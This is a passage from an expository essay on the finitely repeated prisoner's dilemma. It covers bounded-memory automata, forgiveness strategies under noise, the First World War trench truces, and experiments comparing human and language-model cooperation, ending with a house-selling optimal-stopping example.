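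No strategy avoids this problem. If two strategies produce some cooperation, there is a last round in which at least one player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could gain by defecting instead, because her partner already defects in every later round and so cannot punish her. The two strategies are therefore not an equilibrium.

People in experiments often cooperate anyway. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps and three other economists traced this to incomplete information, meaning that players do not know what kind of partner they are facing. Someone who thinks her partner may be a tit-for-tat player, for example, has a reason to cooperate until near the end. This explanation allows for players with perfect memories, but another starts from limits on memory.

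### Strategies as small machines

Nobody can choose from a full list of strategies for a long repeated game, because each strategy has to specify a move after every possible history. The game theorist Abraham Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than all the world's books have letters.

A finite automaton is a much simpler way to play. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state prescribes a move, and a rule determines the next state based on the current state and the other player's last move. The automaton's size is its number of states. Its only memory of the game so far is its current state.

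Grim trigger is an automaton with two states:

| State | Move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** (start) | Cooperate | Stay friendly | Go to punishment |
| **Punishment** | Defect | Stay in punishment | Stay in punishment |

Always defecting takes one state, and tit-for-tat takes two. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of a player who punishes a defection for three rounds and then cooperates again. This takes at least four states, because the player must track how many punishment rounds are left.

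### Ten rounds with nine states

If both players use grim trigger for ten rounds, each earns 30 points. Suppose that one of them instead defects for the first time in round *k* and keeps defecting. She gets 3 points in each round before that, 5 in round *k*, and 1 in each round after it:

$$3(k-1) + 5 + (10-k) = 2k + 12$$

Waiting until round ten to defect earns the most, 32 points. Defecting from round nine on earns 30, from round eight 28, and from round one only 14.

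An automaton that waits until round ten to defect needs ten states. As long as its partner cooperates, it receives the same input every round, so its next state depends only on its present one. If it returns to an earlier state before it has defected, it will repeat the same cooperative states forever. It therefore needs a separate state for each round up to and including the first defection.

Against grim trigger, an automaton with nine states must first defect by round nine or not at all, so it cannot earn more than 30 points. If both players are limited to nine states and both play grim trigger, neither gains by changing strategy. Mutual grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, even though players with unlimited memory would defect in every round.

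Grim trigger's harshness matters here. Against tit-for-tat, which forgives, an automaton with only eight states can earn 31 points by defecting in round two, counting the rounds from its partner's retaliation, and defecting again in round ten.

The limit on memory also has to be outside the players' control. If either player can add a tenth state, he gains 2 points by using it. His partner then does better to defect a round earlier, and the argument from the last round applies again. Each player would like more memory, but both may lose if both get it. The players must also know each other's limits, since a player who suspects that her partner can count to ten has no reason to trust him in round ten.

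Limiting the players' memory does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is in a game with no fixed end.

### Longer games and larger memories

It would be easy to dismiss all this because most people can count to ten, and the rest can keep a tally on paper. Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let *T* be the number of rounds, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the largest numbers of states that the two players can use. For every positive whole number *k* there is a length *T*₀ such that in any game of at least *T*₀ rounds, if

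$$T^{1/k} \le \min(m_1, m_2) \le \max(m_1, m_2) \le T^k$$

then there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation. The players in this equilibrium may choose among automata at random.

If *k* = 3 and a game of 1,000 rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, players can have anywhere from 10 to a billion states and still average at least 2⅔ points a round out of a possible 3.

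The upper bound is surprising, because an automaton with a billion states could count to 1,000. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, explains that the players use up their memory on purpose. They begin with a string of moves that serves as a password, and following it leaves them too few states to detect that the game is about to end. There are more than a million strings of twenty moves, so even a fairly short password can fill a very large memory if the automaton has to be ready for many possible passwords.

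Neyman extended the theorem in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). He showed that only one of the two players needs a limit on memory, and that the limit can be far above any fixed power of *T*, as long as it grows more slowly than an exponential function of *T*. As the game gets longer, the possible equilibrium averages then come to include every result the payoffs allow that gives each player at least the 1 point a round she could secure by defecting. That range includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible.

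The cooperation result fails if the players' memory grows exponentially with the length of the game. A ten-round game has 1,023 possible histories of the other player's moves to respond to, counting the empty one at the start. An automaton with one state for each history can carry out any strategy, including defecting in round ten whatever happened earlier. Neyman notes that limits this loose leave the equilibrium payoffs the same as for players with unlimited memory.

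A strategy's complexity can also be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out, rather than by its number of states. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* cites a 2005 result that, on this measure, players can sustain cooperation in a game of known length only if the complexity of one player's strategy is much smaller than the number of rounds.

A more serious objection is that the password makes cooperation fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticizes models of this kind because they usually get automata to cooperate by using up their memory on a complicated pattern, which would collapse if moves were sometimes misread. It is also hard to think of people who maintain cooperation by memorizing something useless. Neyman's theorem shows that limited memory can stop backward induction from ruling out cooperation, but real players probably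 don't cooperate through the equilibrium behind the theorem.

### When memory has a price

The players so far have had a fixed amount of memory and no reason to use less of it. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein assumed instead that maintaining each state is a slight burden. His players care first about their average payoff, but if two automata give the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states. His game also repeats forever, so players have no last round from which to reason backward.

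Cooperation still breaks down, because two grim-trigger players never defect and so never use the punishment state. Each can drop that state to simplify its strategy. Both players then always cooperate, and either can gain by switching to always defecting. Rubinstein proved that if players discard every state they have stopped using, they cannot sustain mutual cooperation. They either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other.

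Taking turns works because the threat needs no extra state. Suppose one player defects while the other cooperates, and they swap roles in the next round. With payoffs of 5 and 0, each averages 2.5 points. If a player refuses to cooperate when it is her turn, her partner keeps defecting until she does. He needs the defecting state for his own turns anyway, so he has no reason to drop it. Rubinstein compared this to social institutions and human abilities, which often decay if people do not use them regularly, just as a village may well stop paying its watchman after fifty years without a theft.

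Later work weakened this result. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who choose their automata once, at the start, and so cannot discard a state halfway through. Steady cooperation is then possible if both players defect once at the start, to show that they can punish, and cooperate from then on. Rubinstein illustrates this with a payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator. If that payoff were 5, someone who always defects would alternate between 1 and 5 against such a player. This gives the same average of 3 with only one state, so the opening defection would have to last two rounds. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, showed that the full range of equilibrium payoffs is possible again if players are penalized for using memory and can choose among automata at random.

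Simulated evolution gives some support to Rubinstein's worry, even in games of known length. In a simulation from 1996, a population of automata that mostly defected at first evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised larger automata for their size, but not when it penalised switching between states. Even without penalties, evolution does not always favour cooperation. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar found that partial cooperation could flourish for a long time, but defectors eventually exploited it and wiped it out. He attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to its restricted set of strategies.

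A hard limit on memory can help players cooperate because it stops them from planning a last-minute defection. Lowering their payoffs for using more memory has the opposite effect, because it gives them a reason to give up the threats that keep cooperation going.

### A simple player against a clever one

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet studied repeated games between a player with limited memory, modeled as a finite automaton, and an opponent with no limits. They found that the unlimited player does not always come out ahead. He has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton. In effect, he learns how the automaton works and then gives the best reply. But this makes him predictable, and the simpler player may be able to use that to "blackmail" him.

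For example, suppose the simple player uses an automaton with three states. In the first two she defects, and she moves on only when her opponent cooperates. In the third she cooperates once and then returns to the first. An opponent who always defects never gets past the first state and earns 1 point a round. Although her opponent knows what she is doing, his best reply is to cooperate twice and defect in the third round, which earns him 0, 0 and 5, or about 1.7 points a round. The simple player gets 5, 5 and 0, or about 3.3 points a round, which is more than she would get from mutual cooperation.

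This works because she cannot change her strategy and he can. They must also share some interest, since she has to be able to offer him more than he would get by fighting. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, Gilboa and Samet found that the unlimited player can limit the automaton to its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does.

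Fortnow and Whang write in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that Gilboa and Samet also had to exclude from their theorem "vengeful" strategies, such as grim trigger, which may punish a player forever for one early move. A clever player who defects once to test such an automaton can never undo the damage, so he has no safe way to learn what kind of automaton he is facing. Gilboa and Samet therefore considered only automata that can get from any state to any other.

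Learning can also take longer than the game lasts. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until its opponent happens to play one particular sequence of moves. If the automaton has 21 states, even a clever opponent may need more than a million rounds to find that sequence.

### Players who accept small losses

Forgetful players do not show restraint in the last round in the sense used so far, because they cannot take the advantage of defecting. Players with good memories might decline to take it because the gain is small. In the ten-round game, defecting at the end raises a player's total from 30 to 32. In a 100-round game the gain is still only 2 points, or 0.02 a round, and a player who ignores differences that small can cooperate to the end. Rubinstein credits this approach to the economist Roy Radner, who showed that players can come close to full cooperation in a game of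 known length if each accepts a nearly optimal strategy.

Ghosh and Halpern (2017), in *Games With Tolerant Players*, developed the idea for players who differ in how much they are willing to lose. A player with tolerance *t* accepts any strategy that earns at most *t* less than her best reply. In a π-tolerant equilibrium, where π describes how common each level of tolerance is among the players, everyone uses only strategies they find acceptable, given how the population as a whole behaves. This kind of tolerance is closer to what was earlier called modesty, because the player accepts a smaller payoff for herself and need not disapprove of anything the other does.

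They applied this to a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up *c* points to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Defecting saves *c* whatever the other player does, so cooperation is acceptable to exactly those players whose tolerance is at least *c*. If *c* is 2 and 30% of people have a tolerance of 2 or more, the share of the population that cooperates in equilibrium can be anything from 0 to 30%. Mutual defection is always an equilibrium, since tolerance allows players to accept a loss but doesn't require them to.

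Unlike the equilibrium with nine states, this one survives if the players' memories improve, but it fails when the stakes rise. A trader who would not cheat a customer out of two pounds on his last day in business might do it for two thousand. Ghosh and Halpern suggest that a player may be tolerant because she is indifferent to small differences, or because changing strategy is a nuisance. Neither reason is likely to stop her from pursuing a large gain.

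### People and language models in games of fixed and random length

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared human players with six language models in games with a known end and games with a random one. The human figures came from an experiment published by the economist Pedro Dal Bó in 2005. The fixed games lasted one, two or four rounds, and players knew the length in advance. In the random games, players knew the chance of another round, which was 0, one half or three quarters, so the average lengths matched those of the fixed games. The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

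| Average length | Humans, fixed | Humans, random | Models, fixed | Models, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 rounds | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 rounds | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

People cooperated much more when they did not know which round would be the last, as the theory predicts. But they also made cooperative moves about a fifth of the time in games of exactly four rounds, where backward induction predicts none. Short memory is a poor explanation for this, because anyone can keep track of four rounds. Uncertainty about the other player and a willingness to accept small losses are better explanations.

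The models responded to the wording of the game more than to its incentives. They cooperated twice as often when told there was no chance of a second round as when told the game would last exactly one round, although the two games are the same. They also did not cooperate more when the chance of another round rose from one half to three quarters. With the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues gave them (65 each for cooperating, 35 each for defecting, 100 for exploiting and 10 for being exploited), grim trigger can support cooperation only if that chance is at least 0.54, so a player who worked this out should have cooperated more at three quarters.

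The models behind these averages, all from 2024 or early 2025, differed widely. Claude 3.5 cooperated in at least 98% of its moves in the random games, even when there was no chance of a second round, but in only 25% to 38% of its moves in the fixed ones. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before they answer, defected almost every time in both kinds of game. When the chance of another round was three-quarters, they cooperated in 4.3% and 0.8% of their moves respectively, although lasting cooperation was an equilibrium and would have earned them nearly twice as much as mutual defection.

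## Mistakes and misread moves: when forgiveness pays

The players described so far always make the move they intend and correctly see the other player's move. Real agents make mistakes and misread each other. If both players answer every defection with a defection, one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation that neither wanted.

### Truces in the trenches

During the First World War, soldiers who faced each other across the same strip of ground for weeks often stopped trying to kill each other. Ashworth (1980), in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, called this a "live and let live system". Axelrod relied on Ashworth's book for his account of the truces in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*. He praised its evidence, which came from diaries, letters and reminiscences. Ashworth had found material on almost every one of Britain's fifty-seven divisions, and on average he had over three sources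 for each.

Commanders tried to prevent such arrangements. According to the website Simon Jones Historian, General Smith-Dorrien of the British II Corps banned "unofficial armistices" and swapping tobacco with the enemy on 5 December 1914. Many of his men ignored or forgot the order on Christmas Eve.

Accidents also threatened the truces, because the infantry did not control the guns behind them. A British officer remembered a salvo of shells arriving during a quiet spell, when men from both sides were standing in the open on their parapets. Everyone took cover, and the British began to swear at the Germans. Then a German climbed back up and shouted that he was very sorry, that he hoped nobody was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. The British could tell from the apology that the men opposite had not chosen to break the truce, so they had no reason to punish them.

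Axelrod treated the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this reading, each side gains in the short run by shooting, because a weakened enemy is less dangerous if a major battle comes, but both sides are better off if neither shoots. The statistician Andrew Gelman disagreed, arguing in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated or otherwise, and that holding fire immediately reduced their own risks. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) reported that he had already asked why anyone should think shooting was in a soldier's interest. A man who raises his head to aim may be shot. According to Good Authority, the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same criticism in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

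Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod’s Evolution of Cooperation* (2010) argues that soldiers who held their fire were not passing up a gain. A reader commented that Gelman had ignored repetition. In a single encounter, the reader thought, a soldier would do best to shoot the enemy and go home to fame and money, but men who expected to face each other for months had a reason to hold back. This does not answer Gelman's point, because it explains why soldiers would pass up a gain without showing that there was one.

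Gelman is probably right about most riflemen. A prisoner's dilemma is more plausible for the gunners, who could fire from far behind the line at much less risk, and for the generals, who wanted to wear the enemy down and were not in the trenches themselves. But a stray shell can endanger the peace whichever game the soldiers were playing. Even if both sides want peace, as in the stag hunt, the side under fire may decide that the other has given up on it.

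### How one mistake spreads

Suppose Ruth and Sam both play tit-for-tat, and in round three Ruth defects by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Sam** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

In round four, Sam copies Ruth's defection while Ruth copies his cooperation. In round five they swap roles, and they keep swapping until someone makes another mistake. With the usual payoffs, each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

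The next mistake may end the quarrel or make it worse. While the two players alternate, one is about to cooperate and the other to defect in each round. If the player about to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and mutual cooperation resumes. If the player about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and keep defecting until another mistake.

Now suppose that every move has the same small chance of going wrong. Ruth and Sam can then be in one of three patterns: steady cooperation, alternation or mutual defection. A mistake during steady cooperation or mutual defection always leads to alternation. A mistake during alternation leads to either of the others with equal probability. Each pattern lasts equally long on average, because the chance of a mistake is always the same. In a long game, they therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter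 defecting. Since alternation gives each player 5 points in half of its rounds and 0 in the rest, all four payoffs are equally common, and the average is

$$\frac{5+3+1+0}{4} = 2.25$$

This result does not depend on the error rate. If mistakes are rarer, each pattern lasts longer, but the players still divide their time between the patterns in the same way. Even very rare mistakes therefore lower the average score of two tit-for-tat players from 3 points a round to 2.25, if they play for long enough. But if one move in a thousand goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, so a pair who meet only twenty times will usually finish without one.

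Grim trigger does even worse. After the first mistake, both players soon defect for good, so over a long game with rare mistakes their average score falls to nearly 1 point a round.

### How often to forgive

A player can keep most of tit-for-tat's protection and still escape these quarrels by sometimes forgiving a defection. Generous tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied around 1990, always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after the other player defects.

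If *g* is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff for being exploited. When mistakes are rare and the game is likely to go on for a long time, the most that a player can safely forgive is

$$g = \min\left\{1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

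The first part deters a player from defecting once and then returning to cooperation. She gains *T* − *R*, or 2 points, when she defects. In the next round her partner retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and if he does, she loses *R* − *S*, or 3 points. Her expected loss is at least as large as her gain when 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3.

The second part deters a player from defecting all the time. Her partner forgives her in a share *g* of the rounds, which gives her 5 points, and she gets 1 point in the others. Her average is 1 + 4*g*, and this is no more than the 3 points from cooperation as long as *g* is at most 1/2. The smaller limit is the one that counts:

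$$g = \min\left\{\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{1}{2}\right\} = \frac{1}{3}$$

With these payoffs, a player can therefore forgive up to one defection in three. The limit is lower if the game may end soon, because the other player may never face the retaliation. It falls to about 26% when the chance of another round is 0.9, and to zero when that chance is two thirds, the threshold for plain tit-for-tat.

Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable. If a player forgave exactly every third defection, her partner could keep count and defect whenever the next defection would go unpunished.

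A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage from mistakes. When both players forgive a third of the time, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, each player averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players in a long game. But defectors can exploit a forgiving player. Against someone who always defects, a player who forgives a third of the time gets only 0.67 points a round, while the defector gets 2.33. If the player used plain tit-for-tat instead, both would get about 1.

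Players can also be lenient, meaning they don't punish a first defection. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. It needs one more state of memory than tit-for-tat, and a single mistake cannot set off a run of retaliation between two players who use it. But a partner who works this out can defect every other round without being punished, averaging 4 points a round while the lenient player averages 1.5.

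### People playing with mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle mistakes by adding them to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory for 18 sessions between September 2009 and October 2010. After each round, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8, so a pair could expect to play eight rounds. Each player then moved on to a partner they had not played before.

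Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. Thirty units were worth a dollar. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had, so a player who saw a defection could not tell whether the partner had meant it. For comparison, some groups played the 8-unit version with an error rate of 1/16 or with no errors.

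The researchers looked mainly at the last four games of each session, after players had had some practice. At the error rate of 1/8, players chose to cooperate in 32% of their moves when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium. That share was 49%, 61% and 59% when the benefit was 2, 2.5 and 4 times the cost.

With the highest benefit, the error rate made the following difference. All figures are percentages.

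| Error rate | Cooperative moves | Still cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 42 | 19 |
| 1/16 | 82 | 77 | 47 |
| 1/8 | 59 | 66 | 32 |

People let a first defection pass much more often when it might have been a mistake, and many said afterwards that this was why. They were also more willing to start cooperating again after a punishment. Both measures fell when the error rate rose from 1/16 to 1/8, which surprised the researchers but may be due to chance.

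Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people used. In the three versions that allow a cooperative equilibrium, about 60% used lenient strategies and fewer than 10% used tit-for-tat. About two thirds of the players in the games with errors looked back further than the last round, compared with about a quarter in games without errors.

To find out which strategies did best, the researchers simulated how many units each would earn per game against the mix of strategies people actually used. The columns give the benefit of cooperation as a multiple of its cost.

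| Strategy | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | **29.67** |
| Two defections after two defections in a row | 1.86 | 8.89 | **14.72** | 29.62 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 2.37 | **9.03** | 13.98 | 27.90 |
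| Grim trigger after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always defect | **3.73** | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

Bold marks the best result among the strategies that people used. Permanent defection did best when cooperation was worth little, but a lenient strategy did best in each of the other three versions. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, ordinary grim trigger earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats because it ended cooperation after the first mistake.

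These figures support being slow to anger more than being quick to forgive. When the benefit was twice the cost, the best strategy waited for two bad rounds in a row and then never forgave. With the highest benefit, the version of grim trigger that waited for three bad rounds scored within 2% of the best strategy. Tit-for-tat also did nearly as well, probably because games of about eight rounds left little time for retaliation to build up.

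Lenient strategies could also be exploited. With the highest benefit, someone who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73 units, slightly more than any strategy in the table. The researchers found no evidence that anyone did this. If everyone played tit-for-two-tats, a player could earn more by alternating between defection and cooperation, so everyone playing it is not an equilibrium.

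Many people did not learn to cooperate. In the version with the highest benefit, 23% seem to have defected all the time, although this earned the least. Someone who never tries cooperating has little chance to find out that it earns more, and random errors make this harder to notice.

The researchers concluded that people were lenient and forgiving mainly because they expected to earn more that way. Kindness does not seem to explain the leniency. At the end of each session, the players could give money to a stranger who could not repay them, and those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a first defection.

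Colin Camerer and colleagues retested the study in a 2016 project on whether economics experiments replicate. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the retest as a success, meaning it found an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. That confirms the direction of an effect but not the size of every figure above.

### Judging someone after two looks

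Tit-for-tat and its variants need partners who meet repeatedly. In a larger community, people often have to decide how to treat someone they have never dealt with. A shopkeeper may give a newcomer credit because she saw him hand in a lost wallet. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, because people earn help from one person by helping another.

Mistakes can also spread through reputations. Suppose Leo wrongly believes that Mia is selfish and refuses to help her. Nora knows that Mia is generous, so when she sees Leo refuse, she decides that he is selfish. If she then refuses to help Leo, people who like him may think badly of her. Earlier theory suggested that reputations could sustain cooperation only in societies with complex norms and public institutions to settle who was good or bad.

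Sebastián Michel-Mata, Corina Tarnita, Joshua Plotkin and others found a much simpler solution in a mathematical model published in *Nature*. Lab Manager's *A Method of ‘Look Twice, Forgive Once’ Can Sustain Social Cooperation* describes their rule, which is to watch two of a person's interactions with others and cooperate if at least one of the actions was good. In the model, people meet in pairs to play a one-shot game in which each can help the other at a cost. They update their opinions of one another by watching other people's interactions, and they occasionally change strategy.

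To see how a second look helps, suppose observers misread one action in ten, and compare someone who always helps with someone who never does.

| | One look | Look twice, forgive once |
|---|---|---|
| An observer wrongly condemns the helper | 10% | 1% |
| Two observers disagree about the helper | 18% | 2% |
| An observer wrongly accepts the defector | 10% | 19% |

The rule almost eliminates false accusations against people who help, so observers nearly always agree about them. It also lets more defectors escape accusation. This tradeoff is good when most people cooperate and the main danger is a feud among them, but it would be bad in a population full of defectors.

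In an interview with Templeton Ideas, Plotkin explained why people should not forgive endlessly. If they did, they would think well of everyone, and defectors could exploit them without ever getting a bad reputation. The same can happen if people observe someone too many times and still require only one good action to think well of him. At the error rate in the table, an observer who watched a constant defector ten times would have a 65% chance of mistaking at least one defection for a good action.

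In the model, strategies of looking more than twice or forgiving a different share of bad actions could not displace "look twice, forgive once", and neither could always cooperating or always defecting. Tarnita said that individuals did not typically evolve to use all the information available, even when it was free. Plotkin added that people should start afresh after two looks instead of keeping a long record. Here, as in the games with a known end, agents with short memories can cooperate at least as well as those who remember everything.

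The rule comes from a model, and Plotkin said his team had done no fieldwork to see whether people follow it. The model also does not distinguish minor wrongs from serious ones. He acknowledged that in some areas of life people might not forgive even one offence. For example, a parent who saw a babysitter hit a child would be foolish to wait for a second observation.

### Strategies written by language models

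In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, language models chose their moves one round at a time. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) instead had models write complete strategies and tested how they performed with and without noise. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in English, and a model from the same company turned them into code.

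He repeated this with three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, another also asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first answer, and the last disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. In the noisy matches each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, so a match contained about 200 mistakes.

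Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate evolution in a population of twelve agents. Each agent was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and randomly picked one of its type's 25 strategies for every match. Agents with higher scores tended to replace those with lower ones, and each run continued until only one type was left. He ran the simulation 500 times for each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, averaged over the three kinds of prompt.

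| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 27 | 34 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 32 | 48 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 33 | 53 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 23 | 32 | 59 |

If scores had no effect, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs that started with equal numbers of each type, and in 67% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve. Without noise, they took over much less often, because they scored poorly against each other while cooperative agents scored well together. For example, when the prompt described the game directly, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies scored less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

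Noise removed most of this advantage. Aggressive agents took over more often for every model and every kind of prompt, and the averages in the noisy columns are close to what chance would produce. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that cooperative strategies may be vulnerable if they depend on clear signals of cooperation, as tit-for-tat does. As the calculation for Ruth and Sam shows, cooperative agents lose the benefit of cooperating if they spend much of their time retaliating against each other's mistakes.

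The differences between developers are harder to interpret. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no noise, aggressive agents took over in 14% of the runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three models. With an aggressive majority and noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest figure, 77% with the disguised prompt. So which of the two Google models looks more aggressive depends on the conditions. Since each company's model also wrote the code, a difference in coding ability could look like a difference in willingness to cooperate.

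Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed that problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code for strategies from four Chinese developers. With the direct prompt, an equal start and no noise, the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over ranged from 1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5%, the same as for the four American models, so developers differed more from one another than the two countries did.

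Other studies agree only in part. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Payne and Alloui-Cros, using a different tournament design, also found Google's models more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. But Willis and colleagues, who invented the method Zúñiga Bolívar used, later simulated hundreds of agents that copied successful behaviour and found that newer models made the results worse for the group.

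### How much the wording matters

Two papers by one team suggest caution about all such comparisons. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and varied details that a researcher might think unimportant. They told each model that it was a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and presented this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table. They also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related language, and varied the format of the history of play.

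*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives updated figures for the same design, so the papers are not independent tests. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of their moves if the description was in plain prose and in 23.0% if it was a bulleted list. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, from each kind of change. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant with 30 games per condition.

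| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the player's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Language describing the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history of play | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

The format of the history mattered much less than the layout of the description. The format had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-5.2. The measured effect on Gemini was larger and may be real, but 30 games were too few to establish it.

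The layout often had a larger effect when the opponent was another model. Changing from prose to a bulleted list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek's shift was smaller against its copy than against fixed strategies. If a change in layout makes both players slightly more likely to defect, each may then react to the other's defections, much as two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after one defects by mistake.

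Ye and colleagues tested models that chose each move in turn, so their figures do not carry over directly to the tournaments of written strategies. The tournament results also depend on the prompt. When aggressive agents started in the majority and there was no noise, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive agents took over in 22% of runs with the direct prompt and 46% with the disguised one. Another set of prompts could easily change the rankings of developers. The finding that noise helps aggressive agents is more secure, since it held for all four models with all three kinds of prompt, although Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies for each combination of model and prompt.

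## Settling for enough and doubting one's own judgement

The players in the repeated games wanted as many points as possible, and they forgave defections mainly because doing so earned them more. A modest agent may instead restrain herself because she wants only a limited amount, or because she suspects she is wrong to think badly of what other people do.

### Taking a good enough offer

Suppose a woman is selling her house. Offers come in one at a time, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Getting each offer costs her 2 in advertising and time, and earlier offers stay open. She has to decide when to stop waiting and accept the best offer so far.

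If her best offer so far is *r*, the next one beats it with probability (100 − *r*)/100. When it does, it beats it by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. Her expected gain from waiting for one more offer is therefore

$$\frac{100-r}{100} \times \frac{100-r}{2} = \frac{(100-r)^2}{200}$$

She should keep waiting as long as this is more than the cost of 2. The two are equal when (100 − *r*)² = 400, so *r* is 80 and she should accept the first offer above 80. The table compares this threshold with other stopping points.

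| Accepts the first offer above | Offers needed, on average | Average price | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| **80** | 5 | 90 | **80** |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

A seller who aims 10 too high loses 5, but if she aims 10 too low she loses less than 2. She therefore has some reason to err on the low side when she doesn't know the market well.

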